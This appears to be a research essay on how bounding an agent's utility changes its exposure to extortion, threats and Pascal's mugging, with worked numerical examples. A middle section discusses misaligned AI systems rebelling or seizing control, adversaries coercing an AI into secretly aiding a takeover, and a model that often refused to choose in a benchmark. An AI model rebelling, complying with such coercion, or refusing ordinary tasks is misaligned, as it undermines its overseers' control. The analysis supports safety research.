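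Bounding utility can also make an agent prefer a ruinous gamble to a sure loss. If the agent must choose between losing $100,000 for certain and an even chance of losing $1 million or nothing, an agent with linear utility takes the certain loss, which has a utility of −100, compared with −500 for the gamble. The truncated agent prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is only −50. The agent with tanh(*v*/100) also prefers the gamble, at −0.5, to the certain loss, at −0.76. The agent with tanh(*v*/10,000) accepts the certain loss, as its owners would want, but its bound gives it almost no protection from the hacker.

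Pratt's theorem shows that no choice of curve avoids this. Any smooth increasing function that raises the critical risk for every threat within a range of outcomes also lowers the agent's aversion to every risk in that range. If the owners want the agent to treat storms properly, they have to leave its utility unchanged for every outcome a storm could cause.

But truncation doesn't weaken threats to destroy $100,000 of cargo or less. If the hacker threatens to destroy $80,000 of cargo, the critical risk for a $10,000 demand is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent, whether the owners have truncated utility at −100 or left it linear. If he threatens to destroy $100,000 of cargo, it is 10 per cent in both cases. The truncated agent's critical risk was also 10 per cent for the $1 million threat, so the hacker can reduce that threat to $100,000 and still get as much from the truncated agent.

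Squashing has no such sharp boundary. Under tanh(*v*/100), the critical risk for the $80,000 threat rises from 12.5 to 15 per cent because the curve is already flattening. The agent's attitude to small storms changes correspondingly.

### Armstrong's cut-off

*Change utility, reduce extortion* (Armstrong, 2017) deals with storms by placing the cut-off below any level of utility that a storm could cause. The designers take the friendly AI system's unbounded utility function, *U*, and look for a level that it would never fall below "naturally and realistically". Armstrong presented the proposal as a crude hack, because there was still no full solution to extortion.

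Armstrong uses "naturally" to mean that incompetence or indifference would not be enough to push *U* below this level, and some AI system would have to lower it on purpose. "Realistically" means the designers are confident that *U* is extremely unlikely to fall below it, either by chance or because somebody has built an AI system to minimise *U*. The modified function, *U*′, equals *U* above the level and is flat below it.

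Suppose the shipping company's worst run of storms and accidents could cost $5 million. The owners put the cut-off at *v* = −5,000, and the agent buys insurance exactly as before. With 5 per cent credibility, a hacker able to destroy $50 million of ships and cargo can now extract up to $250,000, down from $2.5 million. But the hacker who threatens $1 million of cargo can still get $50,000, because his threat stays above the cut-off.

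So *U*′ only removes the leverage that comes from threatening something worse than bad luck could bring about. That may still leave a threatener with a great deal of leverage over a friendly AI system. If an indifferent AI system could wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal, extinction counts as a natural outcome in Armstrong's sense. The cut-off then has to be at or below extinction, and a threat to kill everyone works as well as it did before. But the modified system would concede no more to prevent a fate that *U* ranks below the cut-off, such as torture on an enormous scale, than to prevent an outcome at the cut-off.

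Armstrong thought that being wrong about such outcomes would do little harm to the system's performance, since they are so unlikely to come about by chance. The system would also still want to get back above the cut-off if it fell below it, but it would prefer a small chance of doing so to a certain recovery that left it below. Suppose an attack has cost the shipping company $20 million, so *v* is −20,000. The agent can either recover $14 million for certain, which would bring *v* to −6,000, or take a 1 per cent chance of recovering everything. The certain recovery is worth nothing under *U*′, because both −20,000 and −6,000 are below the cut-off. The gamble is worth 1 per cent of 5,000, or 50, so the agent gambles.

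Armstrong acknowledged that people might be unhappy with the flat part and offered a second function, *U*″, which also agrees with *U* above the cut-off. Below the cut-off, the system again prefers higher values of *U* to lower ones, but a threatener would have no reason to push *U* that low and would aim for the cut-off itself. *U*″ must therefore be at its lowest at the cut-off and jump upwards just beneath it.

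We can build such a function for the shipping company. A loss of exactly $5 million has a utility of −5,000. A slightly larger loss has a utility of −4,000, and as the loss grows further, utility falls towards −4,500 without reaching it. The agent now prefers losing $6 million to losing $20 million, as it should. The hacker who controls $50 million of property does best by threatening to destroy exactly $5 million of it. At 5 per cent credibility, that threat gets him up to $250,000, while a threat to destroy all $50 million would get him about $225,000.

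The jump makes the agent rank some losses wrongly, though. In our version, it would rather lose $50 million, with a utility of about −4,500, than $4.8 million, with a utility of −4,800. The owners could make the jump smaller, so that utility for losses above $5 million runs from −4,999 down towards −4,999.9. The agent would then get the order wrong only for losses between $4,999,000 and $5 million. But the hacker would have hardly any reason to stop at the cut-off, and the difference between losing $6 million and losing $50 million would be worth less than one unit to the agent, or $1,000 at today's prices.

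Armstrong conceded that *U*″ behaves oddly around the cut-off, but replied that the system would not want to be there and would almost certainly never get there by accident. A threatener could deliberately put it there, however, by aiming at the cut-off and carrying out the threat. The system would then be at the one point where making things slightly worse raises its utility. In our version, destroying one more dollar's worth of cargo would raise the agent's utility from −5,000 to about −4,000. *U*′ creates no such incentive, so the designers have to choose between a system that is indifferent to how bad an extreme disaster is and one that may want to make it worse.

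(Readers of the proposal also raised threats to withhold rewards, and threateners who first let the system's utility rise. Both depend on what happens above the status quo, which neither function changes.)

### Adding before or after squashing

So far, we have counted both the payment and the lost cargo as changes in a single quantity, *v*, and then truncated or squashed *v*. If an agent cares about several things, its designers could instead bound each one separately and add the results. This choice affects what a threat can extract.

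In an online discussion of bounded utility, one commenter suggested mapping an unbounded utility function onto a finite interval. Another objected by describing a choice between two buttons. One cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer, and the other cures 1,000,000 and gives the person who presses it a dollar. The objector expected that an agent whose utility levels off as more people are cured would take the dollar and leave one person uncured.

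The commenter answered with an example in which each life has an unbounded utility of 10 million and the dollar has a utility of 1. The first button is then worth 10,000,010,000,000 and the second 10,000,000,000,001. An increasing function gives the larger total the larger value, however much it compresses both, so the agent cures the extra person. The commenter did all the adding with unbounded utilities and used bounded ones only to calculate expected values.

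The objection is right about an agent that bounds the value of the lives first and then adds the dollar. Suppose it replaces the value *x* of the lives with 10¹² × tanh(*x*/10¹²), which is almost the same as *x* for small numbers of people. At a million lives, the curve is so flat that one more life adds only about 0.08, while the dollar still adds 1, so the agent takes the dollar.

If the agent adds first and then applies a strictly increasing function, its choices between certain outcomes stay the same. It will always give up $10,000 to save $1 million of cargo if it is sure that both will happen as described. This kind of squashing can therefore protect it only from threats that it doubts. (Some threats combine enormous harm with a minute probability, which was what the commenters were mainly discussing.)

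Another participant sketched a formula that adds first, without seriously recommending it as anyone's utility function. It rates each person's happiness in each short period of time between −1 and 1, adds up the ratings and squashes the total to keep it between −1/*h* and 1/*h*, where *h* is a tiny positive number. (The formula also stretches each rating slightly before adding, but this makes almost no difference when *h* is tiny.) Making *h* tiny keeps the result very close to a plain sum for modest populations and lifespans, but it also means that the bound gives them very little protection. Suppose giving in would lower the sum of the ratings from 0 to −10, and carrying out the threat would lower it to −1,000. If *h* is 1/10,000, the critical risk is about 1 per cent, the same as for the shipping company with tanh(*v*/10,000).

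Bounding each part of a loss separately lets a threatener get around the bound by spreading the damage over more parts. Suppose the $1 million of cargo is spread evenly over ten ships, and the owners truncate the loss on each ship at −100 before adding. The hacker threatens all ten. Each loss of $100,000 just reaches its cut-off, so the total is −1,000, the critical risk for a $10,000 demand is 1 per cent, and he can get $50,000 at 5 per cent credibility. If the owners had added up the losses before truncating, the total would have been −100 and he could have got only $5,000. The total would also have been −100 with separate cut-offs if all the cargo had been on one ship. If the number of ships is unlimited, separate cut-offs put no lower bound on the total.

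A reader's comment reproduced in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes the opposite gap for promises. An agent's utility might level off as the number of happy people increases, but still rise without limit as any one person becomes happier. Such an agent would refuse to pay five dollars for a vast number of happy copies of someone, but it could still fall for an offer to create one copy and make her unimaginably happy. A threatener could exploit the same gap by concentrating the harm on a single victim.

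Scale also matters again when the terms are squashed separately. Suppose the owners squash the lost cargo with tanh(*v*/100) but leave the payment in thousands of dollars. Losing all the cargo then lowers the agent's utility by 1 and paying $10,000 lowers it by 10, so the agent refuses to pay even if it is certain that the hacker will act. It would also refuse to spend $2,000 on a fire crew that was certain to save the cargo. If the owners multiply the squashed term by 100, losing the cargo lowers utility by 100 and the critical risk returns to 10 per cent. Multiplying only one term changes how many dollars the agent will give up for its cargo, so it is not a rescaling.

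## How do an upper bound and the agent's present position affect its exposure?

A ceiling on utility puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be, and it can make an agent much easier to extort. Suppose the owners of the shipping company give their agent the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01*v*), where *v* is still the change in the company's assets in thousands of dollars. Utility is 0 at today's level and can never exceed 1, but it has no floor. Paying the hacker's $10,000 takes it to −0.105, and losing the $1 million of cargo takes it to about −22,025. The critical risk is 0.105/22,025, or about 0.0005 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for an agent with linear utility. (The system with $10 million in the previous section had the same critical risk, because its curve had the same shape over the threatened range.)

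The curve fails the average-slope condition. Each further loss of $100,000 makes the curve about 2.7 times as steep, so the last dollar of cargo lost matters roughly 22,000 times as much to the agent as the first.

At 5 per cent credibility, the hacker can now get about $700,000, where an agent with linear utility would have paid at most $50,000. For large threats, the most this agent will pay is close to

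threatened loss − $100,000 × ln(1/*q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *q* at 5 per cent, the second term is about $300,000 however large the threatened loss is. A threat to destroy $10 million of property could therefore extract about $9.7 million.

### Paying AI systems not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AI systems not to rebel, and its proposal relies on a function of this form. A system might turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and might try to seize control. If its utility is linear in resources and it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe, it will want more than half the universe as payment for cooperating.

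Suppose a system's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars, and a failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. A promise of $394 is then enough to make it prefer cooperation to a rebellion with a 50 per cent chance of success, even if it sees only a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep the promise. Utility cannot exceed 1, so the rebellion's expected utility is at most 0.5, however large the prize. The expected utility of cooperating for a promised *x* dollars is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. If the system discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

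This argument depends on the ceiling, because without one there would always be some prize large enough to make rebellion attractive. The exponential form also keeps the system from becoming bolder as it gets richer. Adding *k* dollars to its wealth multiplies every difference in utility by e^(−0.01*k*), which leaves its choices unchanged. Developers who want to reward the right choices in training therefore don't need to know how rich the system thinks it is.

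The paper is about deals with AI systems, so applying its utility function to extortion is an inference, though a fairly safe one mathematically. By Pratt's theorem, the risk aversion that makes these systems willing to accept small payments also makes them more likely to give in to small threats.

The paper's appendix gives the example of an AI system that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01*p*), where *p* is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It will give up a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. The blue paperclips can add at most 1 to its utility, while the red ones would lower it by about 485 million, so even a one in 100 million chance of them lowers its expected utility by about 4.85.

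Suppose somebody threatens to make the 2,000 red paperclips, and refusing raises the probability of this by one in 100 million. Under the payment rule, a system with a score of 0 would accept up to 176 red paperclips to appease the threatener, but with linear utility it would accept none.

### Could the developers outbid a threatener?

*Risk-Averse AIs* discusses the system's fear of catastrophe mainly as a possible motive for rebelling. It argues that such a system cares almost as much about making a catastrophe less bad as about preventing it. If the system can spend $394 on 394 blue paperclips, the outcome with 2,000 red ones becomes only about 2 per cent as bad, so the system has a strong reason to keep a paying job.

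A reader asked what would happen if a foreign adversary threatened to destroy the system's data centres, or to make red paperclips, unless the system secretly helped it take over the world. One of the paper's authors replied that risk-averse systems would probably handle threats quite well. On this view, the system mostly wants to avoid the case where the adversary carries out the threat and the system has no pay to spend to soften the catastrophe.

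Suppose the adversary will act with probability 2 per cent if the system refuses and 1 per cent if it complies. The system has a 90 per cent chance of getting its pay if it refuses and no chance if it complies. The chance of a catastrophe with no pay to soften it is then 2% × 10% = 0.2 per cent if the system refuses and 1% × 100% = 1 per cent if it complies, so it refuses.

The reader objected that the adversary could choose a harm that no salary could offset, such as launching red paperclips into space and then destroying the Earth. The system would then compare a 2 per cent chance of the harm if it refuses with a 1 per cent chance if it complies, and it would comply. The author suggested that developers could promise extra pay to any system that produced evidence of a threat, or could make smaller threats of their own. That might work against some adversaries. But the system's decision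 depends on how many times likelier the harm becomes if it refuses, and hardly at all on how likely the harm is, so it would also comply if the probabilities were two in a million and one in a million.

Another reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* called such systems "easy to manipulate by adversaries". That seems right for a system with no floor, unless its developers' promises are much more believable than the adversary's threats. The author gave some reasons to expect they would be. Developers can watch the system closely and build a record of paying it, and a supposed adversary might be the developers running a test.

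### Can training produce such an agent?

Developers can realistically train a system only on small gambles, but a rebellion would be an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical ones with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time. This rose to around 70 per cent when they trained it on worked answers, 52 per cent with pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 per cent when they adjusted its internal activity directly. They concluded that the caution carries over at least partly, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

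A second group, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), described the desired character instead of giving examples of choices. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, they trained four models to behave as though first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse" were always in view. They then varied the form of the test, for instance by giving probabilities in words or having the model act through a software tool. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained with the earlier methods. On the two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. As side effects of the training, the larger Gemma model turned down favourable gambles it should have accepted, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

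In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first gives it an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 per cent chance of losing everything. The second gives it a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 per cent chance of losing everything. An agent with the target utility function takes the first, because losing $70,000 is so bad for it that it picks whichever gamble is less likely to lose everything.

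Such an agent would be very easy to extort. If it saw a 5 per cent chance that somebody would carry out a threat to empty its account, it would hand over up to about $69,700 of its $70,000. An agent with linear utility would pay at most $3,500. These experiments measured choices between gambles, so we don't know whether the trained models would give in like this, and a model that has learned the target function only roughly might not.

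Most current models do not seem to be very risk-averse without such training. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens in a game and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 guaranteed tokens, and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they treat as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other newest models, except for Claude Opus 5.5, which was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. The gambles had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how any of these models would treat a small chance of a very large loss.

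### Raising the agent's utility before threatening it

Starting wealth makes no difference to an agent with an exponential utility function, but it can make a large difference to other bounded agents. A floor would not stop the strategy a commenter on *Change utility, reduce extortion* described, in which a threatener lets the friendly AI system's utility rise very high and then threatens to take it away.

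With Armstrong's cut-off at a loss of $5 million, a hacker with 5 per cent credibility could extract at most $250,000. If the company first grows by $5 million, he can threaten a loss of $10 million before reaching the cut-off, so he can extract $500,000. But this is no more than an agent with linear utility would pay to avoid the same loss.

Adding a ceiling makes matters worse. The table shows an agent with utility tanh(*v*/100) at three starting points. In each case, the hacker demands $10,000 and threatens to destroy $1 million of assets. The last column gives the most he could get if his threat is 5 per cent credible.

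| Starting *v* | Utility lost by paying | Utility lost if he acts | Critical risk | Largest demand it will meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −300 | 0.0009 | 0.0049 | 18% | $2,570 |
| 0 | 0.0997 | 1.0000 | 10% | $5,004 |
| +300 | 0.0011 | 1.9951 | 0.05% | $155,200 |

When the company is $300,000 richer than today, the threatened loss is twice as large in utility. More importantly, paying lowers the agent's utility by only about a ninetieth as much as it would today, because the agent is so close to its ceiling that losing $10,000 makes little difference. It now pays three times as much as an agent with linear utility would, although the same function at *v* = 0 cut the hacker's leverage by nine-tenths.

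If the hacker has to pay for the company's rise himself, the trick fails. An agent that has paid the most it is willing to pay is as well off as if it had refused and risked the threat being carried out. A gift makes the agent richer whether or not he carries out the threat, so refusing becomes more attractive, and even after paying its maximum the agent has more money than it would have had without the gift. In our example, he gives the company $300,000 and can get back at most $155,200. He benefits only if the gift costs him much less than it is worth to the agent, or if he just waits while the company prospers, which is the possibility the commenter had in mind.

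The same commenter suggested that the AI system might deliberately stop growing before it reached the level at which it expected a threat. Our agent would seldom want to do this, because if it grows to +300 and then pays the full $155,200, it still has $144,800 more than it has today. It would prefer to stay at 0 only if it expected the later threat's credibility to exceed about 50 per cent. The commenter also noted that a more successful system might be better able to resist.

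One might think that an agent near its floor has nothing left to lose, and so cannot be threatened. At −300, losing another $1 million lowers utility by only 0.0049, about a two-hundredth of what it costs at 0. But the cost of paying has shrunk to less than a hundredth as well, so the critical risk has risen only from 10 to 18 per cent. At −600, both costs are about 400 times smaller than at −300, and the critical risk is still 18 per cent. This far down, tanh(*v*/100) is almost exactly −1 + 2e^(0.02*v*), which is another exponential curve, so moving further down only rescales the agent's choices. (An agent with truncated utility is different. Below the cut-off it really does have nothing to lose, and it is indifferent between paying and refusing.)

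The agent resists threats better near its floor because it has become willing to risk large losses, which can lead to terrible choices. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a theory on which the badness of many people's suffering has a limit. A coin toss determines whether 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year or one person has an enjoyable day. If 10¹⁰ people's suffering is already close enough to the limit, the theory favours raising the number of sufferers to 10⁸⁰ in exchange for a second enjoyable day.

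### When the agent doesn't know where it stands

The shipping company's agent can look up its assets, but an AI system that cares about everybody's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, may not know how close it is to its ceiling or floor. This problem is known as the Egyptology objection, after an older argument in population ethics that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians cannot be relevant to whether to have a child today. If utility levels off as the total welfare in history increases, the system may have to study ancient Egypt before it can decide what to do now.

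Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible. They argue that greatly improving the lives of the billion or so people in extreme poverty could not be trivial just because many good things had happened in other galaxies.

In extortion, the threatener can also exploit the agent's uncertainty about its present position. Suppose *v* now measures the total welfare in history, and the agent's utility is tanh(*v*/100). Giving in would lower *v* by 10, and the threatened harm would lower it by 1,000. The agent considers *v* equally likely to be −300, 0 or +300. Its critical risk is its average utility loss from giving in divided by its average utility loss from the threatened harm. This is about 3.4 per cent.

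The system would therefore refuse a threat with 2 per cent credibility. But if the threatener convinced it that the distant past was happier than it had thought, so that *v* was certainly +300, it would comply with the same demand under the same threat.

A participant in an online discussion of the objection hoped that the effect would cancel out, because a happy past reduces both the value of the good the system can still do and the value of what it would sacrifice to do it. The effect does cancel out if both fall by the same factor, as they nearly do between −600 and −300. But between 0 and +300, the utility sacrificed by giving in falls by a factor of about 90 while the threatened loss doubles.

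The two always change by the same factor only if the utility function is linear or exponential, and all such functions are unbounded in at least one direction. A function with both a floor and a ceiling therefore cannot avoid the problem if *v* can take any value. The function e^(0.01*v*) − 1 has a floor at −1 and no ceiling. With the same demand and threat, the agent's critical risk is 9.5 per cent wherever it starts. This would protect the agent well against extortion, but if *v* is again in thousands of dollars, the agent would also risk losing $1 million for a one in 1,000 chance of gaining $700,000.

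### Offers of reward

A ceiling on utility protects an agent from extravagant promises. Suppose a stranger asks the shipping company's agent for $10,000 and promises a fortune in return. With linear utility, a promise of $1 billion is tempting even if the chance of receiving it is only about one in 100,000. With tanh(*v*/100), no fortune can raise utility by more than 1, so the agent refuses unless it puts the chance at 9 per cent or more. The function 1 − e^(−0.01*v*) gives nearly the same threshold, 9.5 per cent, but an agent with that function would still pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.0005 per cent chance of losing its cargo.

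*Risk-Averse AIs* relies on this protection when it considers outsiders who might bribe a system away from its developers. If the system believes there is a 51 per cent chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50 per cent chance that an outsider will pay, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. This protection works against bribes, but the outsider could threaten the system instead.

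A ceiling protects this kind of agent against promises better when it is prosperous, which is also when it is an easy target for threats. When it is desperate, it is an easy target for promises. At +300, the agent with tanh(*v*/100) has so little left to gain that it will hand over $10,000 only for at least an 18 per cent chance of the fortune. At −300, it will hand over the same sum for a chance of about 0.045 per cent.

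The upper bound that protects an agent can also make it refuse a large gain to avoid a small risk. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Somebody who accepts 50,000 such offers will almost certainly die at once. An upper bound makes the person stop at some point, which means turning down a tenfold increase in happy life to avoid a 0.1 per cent reduction in the chance of getting it.

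A commenter on Armstrong's proposal suggested that a ceiling would also help against threats to withhold rewards, since losing unlimited rewards could be as bad for an agent as being threatened with unlimited punishment. Armstrong replied that "we would like an infinite carrot", and that capping utility would almost guarantee never getting beyond the cap.

The suggestion faces a further difficulty when the agent expects to end up near its ceiling. Suppose the shipping company is on course to reach +300, and the hacker threatens to hold it at 0 unless it pays him $10,000. An agent with linear utility has a critical risk of 10/300, or 3.3 per cent. With tanh(*v*/100), the critical risk is only 0.11 per cent, because losing $10,000 so close to the ceiling barely lowers the agent's utility.

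## When does a lower bound defeat threats of enormous harm at tiny probability?

In a Pascal's mugging, somebody with almost no credibility makes up for it by naming enormous stakes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who claims to have magic powers from outside our universe and says that he will simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the fourth arrow goes unimaginably further. (The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth betting on.)

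The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he isn't may be nowhere near small enough to offset the number he names. One way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. Suppose that going from 3↑3 victims to 3↑↑3 adds ten binary digits. The probability falls by a factor of 1,024, but the number of victims rises from 27 to 7.6 trillion, so the expected number of deaths is about 276 million times as high. Yudkowsky would not have paid but could not satisfactorily explain why, and he worried that such a threat could override everything else in an AI system's calculations.

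In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger offers a reward. The mugger first threatens to shoot Pascal, but has forgotten his gun. He then promises to come back the next day with more money than he took, and Pascal doesn't believe him. Finally he claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal's utility is unbounded and proportional to his number of happy days, and the money in his wallet is worth one such day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

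A floor on Pascal's utility would not have protected him, because the offer he accepts promises a reward and contains no threat. To refuse it, he needed a ceiling less than 10 quadrillion happy days above his present position. A floor can help only against Yudkowsky's version, where the mugger threatens harm.

### The threshold

Under the payment rule, an agent gives up *C* if *qH* is at least *C*. If its utility has no floor, a threatener with any credibility above zero can succeed by threatening a loss of *C*/*q*. At a credibility of one in a trillion, a threatened loss of 10 trillion units gets him 10 units, and a loss a thousand times as large gets him 10,000. (This assumes that a bigger threat is no less credible, which we will question below.)

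Now suppose the floor is a distance *D* below the status quo. *H* cannot exceed *D*, so no threat can succeed once *q* is below *C*/*D*, however terrible the threatened harm. The table applies this to a demand of $10, assuming the agent values every dollar equally down to its floor and we measure its utility in dollars.

| Distance to the floor (*D*) | Credibility below which no threat gets $10 | Most that a one-in-10,000 threat can get |
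| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 cent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| No floor | None | No limit |

With *D* at 100 or 1,000, a one-in-10,000 threat is almost worthless. With *D* at 1,000,000, the threatener can get ten times what they are asking for. Rescaling the agents' utilities would leave the last two columns unchanged.

Still, even the most distant floor in the table limits what the threatener can get to *qD*, which shrinks in proportion to his credibility. Without a floor, he can get everything the agent has, however little the agent believes him.

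### The same floor and a real disaster

Consider again an agent that gives every death the same weight and regards nothing as worse than the death of all eight billion people alive. If it values a life at $5 million, *D* is $40 quadrillion, and a mugger who wants five dollars fails if his credibility is below one in 8 quadrillion. If the agent were as sceptical as Bostrom's Pascal, who puts the mugger's credibility at one in 10 quadrillion, it would refuse to pay five dollars but would pay four.

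Its designers might want a closer floor, but that would also change how the agent responds to real but unlikely disasters. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in any century is roughly one in 1.5 million. If such an impact would kill everybody, the expected number of deaths is about 5,300, and the agent would spend up to $27 billion on a system certain to deflect the asteroid.

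If the designers raise the floor to a million deaths, the five-dollar mugger needs a credibility of one in a trillion, 8,000 times as high as before. But the agent will spend only about $3.3 million on the asteroid, 8,000 times less than before. The two always change together because both depend on *D*.

If the agent's utility floor is at or below the utility of extinction, which is where Armstrong's cut-off would have to be, the agent still has reason to prevent asteroid strikes. The floor would still limit what Yudkowsky's stranger could gain by adding arrows to the number of deaths he threatens, since eight billion deaths would already take the agent to its floor. An agent that also counted the lives of future generations would need a much lower floor to take extinction as seriously as its designers intended, and would be correspondingly easier to mug.

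### Recklessness or timidity

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. They first define recklessness and timidity for gains, but the versions for losses are the ones that matter for threats.

A theory is negatively reckless if, for any harm and any probability above zero, some finite harm is so bad that risking it at that probability is worse than suffering the first harm for certain. For example, somebody who follows such a theory might accept 1,000 years of suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for much longer. An agent that maximises expected value is negatively reckless exactly when its utility has no lower bound, and a mugger can then exploit it by threatening a large enough harm.

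Negative timidity is equivalent to having a lower bound. It means that for any increase in probability, however small, some harm is so bad that the agent would not accept that much more risk of it to avoid something far worse. Suppose *D*, the most utility the agent can lose, is 1,000,000. A 10 per cent risk of losing 990,000 has an expected loss of 99,000, and a 9.9 per cent risk of any harm has an expected loss no greater than that. So the agent will not accept a 10 per cent risk of losing 990,000 to avoid a 9.9 per cent risk of another harm, even if that harm is a million times worse by any ordinary standard.

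A sequence of prospects shows why we can't avoid both. The first is a year of misery for certain, the second is ten years at a probability of 99.9 per cent, the third is a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on for 50,000 steps. Each step seems to make things worse, since the misery lasts ten times as long and is almost as likely. But if every step is worse and the ranking is transitive, then a year of misery for certain is better than the final prospect, in which the chance of any misery is less than one in a billion trillion. An agent that reasons like this can be mugged, unless it holds that at some step the 0.1 per cent reduction in probability makes up for the misery lasting ten times as long.

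Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity particularly hard to accept. Few people think that additional suffering matters less the more there already is, and some think that within a single life it becomes more urgent. Their objection also applies to an AI system meant to care about suffering. It has less force for an agent that manages a shipping company's money, because the owners may not mind much how it ranks losses greater than everything they own.

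### The trouble with having no floor

Recklessness also has drawbacks. Suppose a threatener will toss a coin until it lands tails. The agent loses 2 units if the first toss is tails, 4 if the first tails comes on the second toss, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 and so on), so the expected loss is infinite. An agent with no lower bound would give up a million units to avoid this gamble, even though it would have only a 1 in 524,288 chance of losing more than that by taking it.

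This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble with losses instead of gains. The agent considers the gamble worse than any of its possible results, because each is a finite loss. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory leads to gambles like this, whether or not it uses expected utility, and they consider this a serious objection to recklessness.

The gamble also conflicts with the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, if we apply it to gambles with infinitely many possible results. The condition requires that some mixture of the status quo and the coin gamble be exactly as attractive as losing $10. But no mixture is, because any chance of the gamble makes the expected loss infinite, and with no chance of it there is no loss. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, likewise concludes that the standard axioms of expected utility require utility to be bounded.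 This answers a common complaint that bounded utility is an ad hoc escape from the mugger, because designers who accept those axioms already have a reason to want a bound, although the axioms do not determine where it should be.

A more recent paper, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), keeps utility unbounded but assigns infinite values of different sizes to such gambles. A 50% chance at a St Petersburg gamble is then worth half as much as the whole gamble, so agents can compare gambles that would otherwise all have the same infinite value. This approach requires us to give up the third condition or restate it to allow infinitely small probabilities. It does not defend against extortion, because any ordinary probability of an infinite loss still outweighs any finite payment.

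Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless agent is vulnerable to threats of infinite harm. Good enough evidence that the threatener is lying will persuade the agent to refuse if the threatened harm is finite, but if it is infinite, the evidence must reduce the probability to zero.

### Is it wrong for numbers to stop mattering?

One argument for bounded utility is that many good things already seem to work this way. A thousand friends are not a hundred times as good as ten. People's sense that more must always be proportionally better is also weaker for extreme numbers than for ordinary ones. Most would not give up a near-certainty of everyone living happily for a trillion years in return for a one-in-a-googol chance of everyone living happily for longer, however much longer that was. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.)

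The argument against a lower bound is that a person whose life is in danger has just as much to lose whether she is the only one or one of a billion, so it is hard to see why her death should count for less because others die too. If even one value has no diminishing returns, the whole utility function is unbounded. *Evaluating the Infinite* makes the related point that under a bound, the value of an additional happy life must depend on how many others there are.

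A lower bound can also lead an agent that cares about a group of people to choose an option that is worse for every member. Suppose the agent is responsible for 200 people, and its utility reaches its floor of −100 when 100 of them are harmed. Under the first option, a coin toss decides which half of the group is harmed. Under the second, there is a 60 per cent chance that all 200 are harmed and a 40 per cent chance that nobody is. Everyone would prefer the first option, which gives each person a 50 per cent risk instead of 60. But the agent chooses the second, because its expected utility is −60, while the first option is certain to take the agent to its floor. Kosonen shows more generally that bounded theories, when combined with the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being, recommend some prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some.

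Philosophers now usually discuss these questions under the name "fanaticism", which is roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) argues that we should accept fanaticism despite appearances. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) defends the more moderate, common-sense view against several recent arguments for fanaticism.

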